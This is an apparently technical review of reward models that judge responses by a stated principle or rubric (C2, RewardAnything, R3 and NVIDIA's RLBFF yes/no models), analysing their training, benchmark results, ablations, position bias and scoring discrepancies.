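Training a scorer to obey negated principles has been less popular, and *C2* (2026) does nearly the reverse. It trains a generative reward model to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before judging with it. If the model finds the rubric misleading, it judges again without one. A SALMON-style model is supposed to follow a principle that asks for evasive answers, whereas a C2-style model would ideally reject it. This caution makes sense for C2's rubrics, because another language model writes them and sometimes gets them wrong. But it would be unhelpful to a user who wants bad examples, perhaps to train a classifier, because the model might mistake their instructions for an error and reject them.

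## RewardAnything and R3: reward models that reason about a stated principle

SALMON's reward model learned only ten principles. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI trained a reward model on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. R3, also from 2025, trained models to accept any written rubric. Both projects built generative reward models, but the teams reached opposite conclusions about how to train them.

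### One call for a whole group

RewardAnything-8B starts from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with eight billion parameters. It takes a principle, the user's prompt and a list of responses as input. It writes its reasoning, gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 5, then ranks them from best to worst. Its standing instructions put the principle above general preferences, except that it should not endorse harmful content.

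In the paper's example, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. The model gives 5 to a playful answer that admits stealing isn't ideal, 4 to a joking offer of legal alternatives, 2 to an answer that cheerfully lists tools for the theft, and 1 to a serious refusal. But it ranks the refusal above the list of tools, which contradicts its scores. GRPO uses the scores, so a policy would get a higher reward for the list of tools than for the refusal.

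The main advantage of this design is that it needs fewer calls. RewardAnything scores ten responses in one call with at most 2,048 tokens of output, while comparing them in pairs takes 45 calls and scoring them separately takes ten. Scoring the responses together should also make their scores comparable.

However, a response's score can now depend on its position and on the other responses in the list. The software hides the responses' names and shuffles their order, which makes any position bias random but doesn't remove it. *RLBFF* later found that RewardAnything tends to favour the first response in a pair. With only five possible scores, any group of ten responses must contain ties, although the ranking could break them. The sample training code on the *RewardAnything* project page sends one response per call, so it loses both the saving and the comparison that come from scoring responses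 together.

### Labels from four judges

Yu and colleagues put together 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for testing. For each training prompt, language models wrote responses meant to follow a given principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each scored and ranked the responses by how well they followed the principle.

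An algorithm combines the four judges' verdicts. It searches each judge's ranking for the longest sequence in which enough judges (three of the four, for example) score each response at least as high as the next. It puts any leftover responses at the end and takes all the final scores from the judge whose ranking supplied the sequence.

This can produce contradictory labels. Suppose the judges split over response A:

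| Response | Judges 1 and 2 | Judges 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Only two judges put A above the others and only two put it below them, so the longest agreed sequence is B, C, D, and A goes last. If the sequence came from judge 1's ranking, A also keeps judge 1's score of 5, so the label gives A the highest score and the lowest rank. Such cases should be uncommon if the judges mostly agree, but nobody checked the training labels by hand. The training set had about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs.

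### Rewarding the evaluator

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with GRPO, so here the reward model is itself the policy. For each example, it writes 20 evaluations of the same list of responses, and each evaluation earns

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The format part checks that the evaluation includes reasoning, has valid syntax and the required fields, covers the responses, and gives scores that match its ranking. The accuracy part measures agreement with the judges' consensus in four ways:

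- a penalty for pairs in the wrong order, which grows with the true difference in score
- similarity between the overall spread of its scores and the true spread
- partial credit for scores close to the true ones
- agreement between the rankings, with extra attention to the top responses

If the true scores for A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, swapping A and B brings a larger penalty than swapping B and C, because the first gap is 3 and the second is 1. The labels contain no reasoning for the model to copy, so it learns by trial and error which reasoning leads to the right scores.

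### RABench

The test set, RABench, uses the 50 principles left out of training. Its prompts come from RewardBench and cover chat, code, maths and safety. Ten language models wrote the responses, and the same four judges and the same algorithm produced the labels.

Two people then checked whether each consensus ranking reflected the principle, and Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both approved. This left 1,002 rankings of about eight or nine responses each, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The two annotators gave the same answer 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Approving a finished ranking is easier than making one, and an annotator might accept any plausible order. The check probably removed bad labels, but it is weaker evidence than rankings that people made independently.

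| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 82.5% | 0.649 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Generative | 81.9% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge | 80.7% | 0.615 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 72.8% | 0.601 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Scalar | 71.4% | 0.429 |
| Qwen3-8B (the backbone) | Judge | 71.3% | 0.530 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Scalar | 64.8% | 0.295 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Judge | 64.3% | 0.310 |
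| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 63.0% | 0.261 |

An eight-billion-parameter model almost matches GPT-4.1 and beats its backbone by 10.6 points. However, the accuracy and Kendall correlation columns don't quite agree. Without ties, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1. This holds almost exactly for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and all three scalar models. But Qwen3-8B's correlation of 0.530 corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%, while its listed accuracy is 71.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.601 corresponds to 80.1%, while its listed accuracy is 72.8%.

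The most likely explanation is that some of their outputs contained no usable scores, and that these were counted as errors in the accuracy figure but left out of the correlation. Qwen3-8B tends to reason at length, so the 2,048-token limit could have cut it off before it gave its scores. If so, training improved the model's judgement by about 6 points, and the rest of the gain came from learning to finish in the required format. A reward model used in training needs to do this reliably, but it is a different skill from following a principle.

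### Why 50% is the wrong baseline

RABench scores GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against reference labels that they helped to produce, as three of the four judges. RewardAnything was trained on labels from the same four judges, so its 81.9% measures how well it predicts their verdicts on new principles. That is useful if the aim is to replace four expensive models with a small one, but it is weaker evidence of agreement with people.

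General quality may also predict the labels. Every response was an attempt to follow the principle, and the models that wrote them ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1. A stronger model will usually write a better response and also follow the principle more closely, so a scorer can do well by rewarding quality and ignoring the principle. Such a scorer would get exactly 50% on a balanced reversal test. Yu and colleagues trained a version of their model without principles, and it scored 67.4% on RABench when tested without them. RewardAnything beats chance by 32 points, so only about 14 or 15 of those points come from stating the principle.

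Ranking responses by a stated principle and ranking them by general quality probably give the most similar results in safety, where FsfairX scores 82.6% and RewardAnything 84.4%. A response that helps with a crime is likely to rank low under almost any principle.

The comparison with scalar models is also hard to interpret because *RewardAnything* doesn't state whether they received the principle on RABench, though it states that the other reward models received it as a system prompt on RM-Bench. If the scalar models didn't receive it, their scores of 63.0% to 71.4% only measure how far their usual preferences overlap with the labels. If they did, the scores may reflect a failure to follow the principle, poor judgement of quality, or both. Either way, RABench doesn't give enough evidence for the paper's conclusion that scalar models struggle to adapt to explicit principles. None of these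 scalar models had been trained on preference reversals, as CARM was.

### The same pairs under five principles

An experiment in the paper's appendix that uses no LLM-written labels gives better evidence that RewardAnything follows principles. Yu and colleagues kept RM-Bench's response pairs fixed and changed only the principle. The figures show how often the model picked the factually correct response.

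| Principle | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 82.6% | 50.4% | 20.5% |
| Length first, then accuracy | 85.7% | 54.2% | 25.8% |
| Length and accuracy equally | 89.2% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy first, then length | 89.1% | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy only | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.5% |

In hard comparisons, the correct response has the less elaborate style, so a judge that considers only length should usually pick the wrong one. But in a third of the hard pairs, both responses are the long version and differ in style only by Markdown formatting, so length barely separates them. If chance decides those pairs, a perfect judge of length would score about 83% on easy, 50% on normal and 17% on hard. RewardAnything scored 82.6%, 50.4% and 20.5%, so it seems to have followed the instruction almost completely, even when this meant preferring wrong answers. The small models in Pitis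 and colleagues' negative-criterion test mostly failed to do this. But length is much easier to judge than a quality like gentle teasing, so the result doesn't show how fully RewardAnything follows more demanding principles.

The paper claims that a clear principle can largely eliminate bias towards style. In the experiment, RewardAnything scored 75.0% on hard comparisons when given only the principle "Good responses are preferred", against 52.6% for Skywork's scalar model. Telling it to judge by accuracy alone added 7.5 points, so most of its resistance to style bias doesn't depend on being told to ignore style.

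Adding detail to a principle can also lower accuracy. When the principle stated that good responses should be accurate and detailed, accuracy on hard comparisons fell to 65.8%. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to ambiguity about how to balance the two goals. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the instruction to favor detail, and the more detailed responses in those pairs were wrong. When they added a rule that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one, accuracy rose to 77.9%. A user who lists several qualities should also specify which one takes priority when they conflict.

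### 86.4 or 83.1

*RewardAnything* reports an overall RM-Bench score of 86.4 and calls it the state of the art. The maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard noticed that the model's four domain scores don't average to that figure:

(76.7 + 90.3 + 75.2 + 90.2) / 4 = 83.1.

*RLBFF*, from NVIDIA, explains the difference. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts gives

(76.7 × 129 + 90.3 × 529 + 75.2 × 228 + 90.2 × 441) / 1,327 = 86.4.

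RM-Bench is supposed to weight chat, maths, code and safety equally. Maths and safety supply 970 of the 1,327 prompts and are also RewardAnything's best domains, so weighting by prompts raised its score. The closest competitor in the table, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 (a reward model that reasons about pairs of responses), scored 83.9 with equal weighting. On that measure, RewardAnything-8B is slightly behind it instead of 2.5 points ahead.

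The correction matters less for resistance to style. It lowers RewardAnything's accuracy on hard comparisons from 84.4% to 81.5%, still well above RM-R1's 76.7%. RewardAnything's accuracy drops only 4.1 points from easy to hard comparisons, while RM-R1's drops 12.8, which is a good result for a model a quarter of RM-R1's size.

### What the ablations removed

Yu and colleagues also removed or changed one part of their method at a time and measured accuracy on RABench.

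| Version | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No format reward | 78.5% |
| Accuracy reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No reasoning when scoring | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Backbone with no further training | 71.3% |
| No principles | 67.4% |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Turning off the reasoning lowered the score by 8 points. This shows that the trained model relies on its reasoning, but the model had learned to score only after reasoning, so the drop doesn't show that following a principle requires it. CARM wrote nothing before scoring and still reached 98.5% on its own reversal test. Reasoning may help more on RABench, whose principles are harder to apply than the ones in that test. Settling the question would require a model trained without reasoning from the start.

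The strangest result is that supervised training on the same data left the model 9 points worse than its untrained backbone. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example outputs instead of trying its own and receiving a reward. Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised training tends to memorise while GRPO generalises, and they compare the supervised version to SALMON.

### Training a policy with one written principle

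A reward model that follows principles should let a developer train a policy without collecting preference data. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They used a single principle throughout, written for this run and not among the 200 principles. Its first priority is safety, but it also discourages refusals of harmless or borderline requests. Warmth, suitable humour and helpfulness come next, with equal weight, and content and tone matter more than presentation.

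They tested the policy on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. It refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B while still refusing most unsafe ones, and more of its refusals offered an alternative. When asked how to slash an ex's tyres, it acknowledged the user's hurt, explained the consequences and recommended a mental health professional. The original model also refused and suggested talking to a friend or counsellor, so the two responses differ mostly in tone.

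The policy also wrote better answers on MT-Bench than both the original model and a policy trained with Skywork's scalar reward model. GPT-4.1 judged that comparison and had also helped label RewardAnything's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

The case study shows that a paragraph of instructions can replace a preference dataset, at least for small changes in a policy that is already fairly safe. It doesn't show that the special training was necessary. A more informative comparison would prompt GPT-4.1, or Qwen3-8B without that training, to judge by the same principle. The paper acknowledges that it did not fully explore how sensitive the model is to small changes in wording, or whether someone could write a principle that manipulates it.

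*AdaPRA* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that carry out long data-science tasks. Its scorer also receives the rubric as input, but it scores the agent's whole sequence of steps and the files the agent produces, and can revise the rubric.

### R3

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed *R3* to handle more kinds of judging. They call it "rubric-agnostic", meaning that it accepts any rubric but still needs one. It takes a task description, the user's request, one or two responses and a rubric, and produces reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. The verdict can be a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or true or false.

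They began with over four million examples from 45 public datasets, covering chat, maths, code, summaries and factual questions, then reduced them in stages:

1. They grouped similar examples together and picked a varied sample of 20,000.
2. They added rubrics where the original data had none. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them for the 1-to-5 scores, and templates with three different wordings supplied the rest.
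3. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged every example and wrote out its reasoning. About a fifth of its reasoning was too long or repetitive, and GPT-4.1 mini shortened anything over 4,096 tokens.
4. They discarded every example where DeepSeek-R1's verdict differed from the original label, which left about 14,000.
5. For a smaller version, they also discarded examples that Qwen3-4B got right five times out of five without reasoning. This left about 4,000.

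They then trained several models to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict, using ordinary supervised training. Copying a stronger model's reasoning in this way is called distillation. These are the RM-Bench scores of the models trained on 14,000 examples:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5% | 84.0% |

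All four models improved. Qwen2.5-7B, the only one that isn't a reasoning model, gained the most, which suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to reason through a comparison. The version based on Qwen3-8B, which is also RewardAnything's base model, comes within 2 points of RewardAnything's corrected score, but on hard comparisons it gets 71.9% against RewardAnything's 81.5%. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, since RewardAnything was given a principle that put accuracy above style.

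On RewardBench, the 14-billion-parameter model rose only from 88.7% to 89.6%. On FeedbackBench, where a model scores single responses against detailed rubrics, the correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.67 to 0.72. Prometheus 2 scored higher, at 0.79, but did much worse than R3 on most other tests.

Anugraha and colleagues also used R3 to supply preferences for training a policy. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates a policy from preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy's score on WildBench, a set of realistic user requests, rose from 15.7 to 23.5 when a 14-billion-parameter R3 model supplied the preferences. It reached 23.3 with a 49-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. These experiments measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether changing the rubric would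 have changed the policy.

### Why supervised training failed in one case and worked in the other

The two papers' results on supervised training seem to contradict each other, but R3's ablations suggest an explanation. Anugraha and colleagues trained one version of their 14-billion-parameter model on only the verdicts and short explanations, without the reasoning. It scored 71.2% on RM-Bench, about 10 points lower than before this training.

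| Training | RewardAnything (8B), on RABench | R3 (14B), on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 81.5% |
| Supervised, without reasoning | 62.3%* | 71.2% |
| Supervised, with distilled reasoning | – | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 81.9% | – |

The asterisk marks an inference. The *RewardAnything* training examples contain a principle, a prompt, responses, scores and a ranking, but no reasoning. Supervised training "on the same data" would therefore have taught a reasoning model to output its scores directly. If so, the ablation changed both the training method and whether the model reasons. GRPO doesn't need reasoning in the data because the model generates its own and is rewarded for it.

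On this account, the harm comes from training a reasoning model on bare verdicts rather than from supervised training itself. Training on bare verdicts lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both projects. The data may also have contributed, since 150 principles are easier to memorise than examples from 45 datasets. A direct test would train RewardAnything's backbone on written reasoning that ends in the consensus scores, then compare it with the GRPO version on RABench. For R3, Anugraha and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning and chose supervised training for both cost and performance.

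Distillation needs a teacher that already judges well, and R3's filter discarded about 6,000 examples where the teacher's judgment didn't match the label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but others must have been hard cases a model could have learned from. GRPO can use such examples because it needs only the label, but it has to generate many evaluations of each one. RewardAnything's training used 24 A100 GPUs and made ten passes through its 4,000 examples, generating 20 evaluations of each example per pass.

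There is weaker evidence for R3 than for RewardAnything that the model follows the criteria it receives. R3's labels came from existing datasets and its rubrics were added afterwards, so the data contain no cases deliberately built so that changing the rubric changes the right answer. The same weakness seems to have let Prometheus 2 ignore its criteria. Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test item requires generalisation because its rubric is new, but the rubrics for pairs and true-or-false questions are variations on a few templates.

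Training without rubrics lowered R3's RM-Bench score from 83.5% to 76.3%, but the rubrics may have helped only by prompting the model to check for correctness, which RM-Bench rewards. When *RLBFF* tested both models on human-labelled pairs with stated principles such as clarity and avoiding repetition, RewardAnything did better than R3, but ordinary scalar reward models did better than both.

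## NVIDIA's yes/no reward model: following a principle at the cost of one token

RewardAnything and R3 write out their reasoning before every verdict, which can take thousands of tokens. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA built a reward model that also follows a written principle but generates only one token. The model reads the prompt, the response and the principle, and they measure how much more likely it is to answer "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the response satisfies the principle. They also trained a slower version that reasons first.

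Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) is meant to combine the strengths of human preferences and verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer. Human preferences cover any topic but don't record why one response won. A checking program has a clear standard, but it can only check correctness, and it may reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Binary flexible feedback gives a yes or no, as a program would, about any quality that people care about.

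### Turning comments into labels

The labels come from written feedback in NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3 dataset, which has 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three annotators wrote a paragraph about each response. One annotator noted that a response had fixed a bug and followed the user's requirements, but that it needed an inline comment on line 5, where "<=" had become "<". That feedback becomes a "yes" for following the requirements and a "no" for including inline comments.

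Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to extract the principles. For each one, it had to quote the supporting text from the comment, then state whether the response satisfied the principle, with "partially" as a third option. They then removed:

- principles whose quotation didn't match the comment closely enough (2.2%), because DeepSeek-V3 had often invented principles when it didn't have to quote
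- "helpfulness" (4.5%), because it describes overall quality and every comment begins with a verdict on it
- principles marked "partially" (13.8%), because annotators mean different things by partial success
- principles that the other annotators of the same response hadn't also raised.

The last step used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that can be compared by meaning, to match similar principles such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information". This was by far the strictest filter, leaving about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions. Looser matching gave 95,000 examples and stricter matching gave 11,000, but both produced less accurate reward models. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted labels, and the majority vote supported 88.9% of them.

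The filter tends to keep general qualities such as clarity, accuracy and relevance, because three people have to mention a principle independently. A demand as specific as those in the RPR data would rarely pass. The 33,000 examples contain 1,414 different principles, far more than SALMON's 10 or RewardAnything's 200, but most are a single word and fewer than 0.1% are longer than five words.

Some responses have a "yes" for one principle and a "no" for another, and the model can predict both labels correctly only by using the principle. But the comments that passed the filter kept only 1.27 principles on average, so at most 27% of them kept more than one. Good responses also tend to get a "yes" for most principles. The model could therefore reduce its training loss considerably by judging only general quality, as Prometheus 2 probably did.

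### One number from a yes-or-no question

The one-token model starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its input is the conversation, followed by a question about whether the response satisfies the principle and the instruction "Only answer Yes or No." Training raises the probability of the correct answer. For a prompt x, response y and principle c, the reward is

r(x, y, c) = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

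Suppose response A fixes a bug but has no comments in the code, and response B has helpful comments but leaves the bug in. The model might give these probabilities, with the small remainder going to other words:

| Response | Principle | P(Yes) | P(No) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correctness of code | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.42 |
| B | Correctness of code | 0.10 | 0.88 | −2.17 |
| A | Inline comments | 0.05 | 0.93 | −2.92 |
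| B | Inline comments | 0.94 | 0.04 | 3.16 |

A wins under the first principle and B under the second. NVIDIA (2025) gives a real example in the model's documentation, using the question "What is 1+1?" and the principle "correctness". The answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875 and "1+1=3" scores −4.875. The first score means that the model assigns "Yes" about 131 times the probability of "No", since e^4.875 ≈ 131.

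The reward has almost the same formula as an ordinary scalar reward model's. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score z = wᵀh, where h is the last hidden state and w is that word's own set of weights. The word's probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all words. That sum is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels:

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = z_Yes − z_No = (w_Yes − w_No)ᵀ h.

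This is the wᵀh of an ordinary reward model, with w_Yes − w_No as the weights. NVIDIA's model keeps the weights that Llama already uses to answer yes-or-no questions, whereas an ordinary reward model has to learn w from scratch. A user can change the standard by putting a new principle in the question, without changing the weights or the one-number output. How well the model applies an unfamiliar principle needs to be tested separately.

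Because the principle comes last, a developer who wants to score one response on ten principles could process the conversation once, store the result, and then process only the ten short questions.

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score also has a meaningful zero point, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely whatever the prompt. But it measures the model's confidence that the response satisfies the principle, which isn't quite the same as how fully the response does so. Two obviously clear responses might score 6.1 and 6.3 without the second being any clearer. In a GRPO group of such responses, these small gaps would become large advantages.

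SALMON (2023) and CARM (2024) already let users direct a scalar reward model with their own principles, so *RLBFF* incorrectly calls this model the first to do so. The new contributions are human comments as training data and a much larger set of principles than SALMON had.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing the principle

Wang and colleagues compared the one-token model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. One of their tests was *JudgeBench* (2024), which has 350 pairs of responses to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Its labels show which response is objectively correct, regardless of style or popularity. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), GPT-4o often did only slightly better than random guessing on JudgeBench, and the reward models of the time scored 59% to 64%.

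The one-token model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench and 83.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.9% and 78.5% for the Bradley–Terry model. The RM-Bench gain comes mostly from hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The Bradley–Terry model fell from 89.2% on easy comparisons to 64.2% on hard ones, while the one-token model fell only from 85.5% to 80.5%.

These comparisons favor the one-token model because Wang and colleagues chose a different principle for each category of question. Their ablations help separate the effect of this choice from that of the training.

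| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, trained on many principles, tested only with "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Same model, with a principle for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

On RM-Bench, training on many principles helped even when the test used only one, so the method may be worthwhile even for a developer who never changes the principle. On JudgeBench, the model scored 7.4 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model, and 5.4 of those points came from choosing a principle for each category. Those 5.4 points amount to only 19 of the 350 pairs.

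Wang and colleagues write that they used the principle that best describes each category. "Correctness of answer" describes maths well, but "ethical compliance" does not describe JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which test logic. One explanation is that they tried several principles and kept the highest-scoring ones. If so, a user with a new task and no labelled answers should expect a score closer to 70.9% than to 76.3%.

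The safety part of RM-Bench has a similar problem. It separates requests a model should refuse from requests it should answer. The one-token model received the principle "safety compliance" for the first group and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the second, which reveals whether the right response is a refusal. It scored 96.9% on safety with these principles and 92.2% with "accuracy of information" for both groups, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 91.4%. To choose principles this way in training, a developer would first have to know whether each request should be refused.

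Small changes in a principle's wording also affect the model's score. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the model scored 74.0% with the principle "accuracy" and 70.1% with "accuracy of information", which means nearly the same thing.

The advantage over Bradley–Terry training also shrinks in a smaller model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the yes/no method scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and 64.0% on JudgeBench, about one point better than the Bradley–Terry version on each. The paper doesn't report how the original 70-billion-parameter Llama performs on the same yes-or-no question without further training. That comparison would show how much of the ability to follow principles came from the 33,000 examples and how much Llama already had.

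### Reasoning before the yes or no

For the slower version, Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B to discuss the response and the principle before ending with "Final Judgment: Yes" or "Final Judgment: No". The reward is again the gap in log probability between the two words, measured at the end of the reasoning. This version scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, where it led the leaderboard in September 2025.

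| | One-token model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Under 0.1 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
| Training time on eight H100 GPUs | 24 hours | 512 hours |
| RM-Bench, maths | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3% | 80.4% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 74.0% | 74.6% |

Reasoning seems to help most when a careful reader could find the mistake by working through the problem. It helps little with factual errors, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, and the reasoning version scored slightly lower on the RM-Bench chat questions, which test for planted factual errors. However, the two versions started from different base models, so some of these differences may not be due to reasoning.

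The difference in speed matters most in policy training. In NVIDIA's run, each batch had 128 prompts with four responses each, or 512 responses to score. Scoring them one after another would take less than a minute with the one-token model and at least 85 minutes with the reasoning model. Real systems score many responses at once, but the reasoning model still does far more computation for each. NVIDIA (2025) sets a limit of 16,000 tokens per response in the example code for the reasoning model.

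### Position bias in RewardAnything

RewardAnything scored 83.1% on RM-Bench but only 62.6% on JudgeBench, below every scalar model in the comparison. On JudgeBench, pairwise judges see each pair of responses in both orders, and Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the correct response both times. They suspected position bias, so they measured RewardAnything's accuracy in each order separately. It scored 77.1% when the correct response came first and 65.1% when the correct response came second.

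Out of 350 pairs, these percentages work out as follows:

| RewardAnything picked the correct response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| In both orders | 219 |
| Only when it came first | 51 |
| Only when it came second | 9 |
| In neither order | 71 |

RewardAnything's verdict depended on the order of the responses for 60 pairs, and in 51 of those it picked whichever response came first. With a single random order for each pair, it would have scored about 71% on average. Position bias therefore explains 8.5 points of its deficit. Recovering those points would put it ahead of the Bradley–Terry model but still behind NVIDIA's one-token model. The remaining gap is unsurprising, since RewardAnything has eight billion parameters and the one-token model has 70 billion.

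The rule that both orders must agree is strict for pairwise judges. A judge that guesses at random gets 25%, while a model that gives each response a random score gets 50%. But the rule detects a bias that matters in training, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order will reward some responses for their position. Both NVIDIA models score one response at a time, so they can't have this bias.

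### PrincipleBench barely requires the principle

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly measure correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test other qualities. They used unpublished annotations from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, in which three people had answered questions about each response, such as whether it contained repetitions or missed key information. Wang and colleagues turned seven of these questions into principles, such as "avoidance of repetition" and "clarity of expression". They kept only the 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one response satisfied the principle and the other didn't.

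| Model | Type | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's one-token model | Scalar | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 89.7% |
| Bradley–Terry model | Scalar | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA's reasoning model | Generative | 83.8% |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Generative | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything (8B) | Generative | 73.5% |
| R3 (14B) | Generative | 67.2% |

The labels come from people, which is an improvement on RABench. But the Bradley–Terry model gets 89.5% without ever seeing the principle. It makes 51 errors and the one-token model makes 41. That difference could be due to chance, and it is poor evidence that a model follows principles. The Bradley–Terry model does slightly better on the pairs about accuracy, with 91.5% against 89.4%.

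A model can do this well without the principle because all seven principles describe ordinary good qualities. A response that avoids repetition or includes the essential information is usually better overall. In the reversal data of Pitis and colleagues, by contrast, a scorer that ignores the criterion can't score above 50%. NVIDIA's annotations could probably supply a similar test, since some pairs must contain an accurate but repetitive response and an inaccurate but concise one. Without such a test, NVIDIA's results show that the one-token model is a good reward model whose scores respond to the wording of the principle, but not how reliably it reverses a preference on request.

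The reasoning model scored 83.8%, lower than every scalar model, which is surprising because it was the most accurate model on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on maths, code and logic, which rewards only correct answers, may lead reasoning models to focus on correctness when they reason about a response and to neglect qualities such as clarity or repetition.

The scores for individual principles only partly support this explanation. The reasoning model trailed the one-token model by 17.9 points on repetition and 15.2 on relevance, as the explanation predicts. But it also trailed by 5.4 points on accuracy, where a focus on correctness should have helped. The reasoning model scored 100% on whether the response was in the right language, compared with 87.5% for the one-token model.

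Another possible cause is the reasoning itself. After writing an argument that a response is clear, a model is usually almost certain to answer "Yes". If the reasoning model reaches the same verdict on both responses, the remaining difference in their scores may be mostly noise. The one-token model answers without writing an argument first, so its probabilities may keep more of the difference between a fairly clear response and a very clear one. One could test this by checking how often the reasoning model gives both responses in a pair the same verdict.

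RewardAnything and R3 score lower partly because PrincipleBench's scoring rule also requires pairwise judges to pick the right response in both presentation orders.

### Training Qwen3-32B against the reward model

Wang and colleagues then used the reasoning version to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-32B. They paired each prompt with a principle that annotators had raised about earlier responses to it, which makes the principles more relevant than SALMON's randomly selected ones. They gave the principle to the reward model but not to the policy. Because each prompt has only one principle, a false answer could earn a high reward when that principle is clarity.

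| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Trained with the Bradley–Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained with the reasoning model | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 | 64.2 |

The trained policy was roughly level with o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, both now outdated, at less than 5% of their running cost. The clearest gain was 11.6 points on Arena Hard v2, where Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with one from o3-mini. Wang and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge because GPT-4.1 strongly favours OpenAI's models. They didn't use the benchmark's correction for length and formatting because they found that the corrected scores depend on which other models' results are stored on the user's computer. Longer or more heavily formatted answers could therefore account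 for some of the gain.

It's also unclear how much the principles contributed, because the reward model that uses them also reasons before scoring, while the Bradley–Terry model gives a score immediately. A reasoning reward model trained only on general helpfulness would have been a better baseline. Wang and colleagues also didn't train policies under different principles to see whether the policies' behaviour changed accordingly.

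Wang and colleagues did train a policy with the one-token model, but they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its Arena Hard v2 score rose from 5.7 to 11.9 and its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2. They attribute the lower final scores to the reward model's lack of reasoning, but most of the difference existed before training, when Qwen3-32B already scored 44.0 on Arena Hard v2. The one-token reward model can therefore improve a policy, but without a Bradley–Terry run on the same Llama model, we can't tell whether the principles helped.

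### NVIDIA's reward models in 2026

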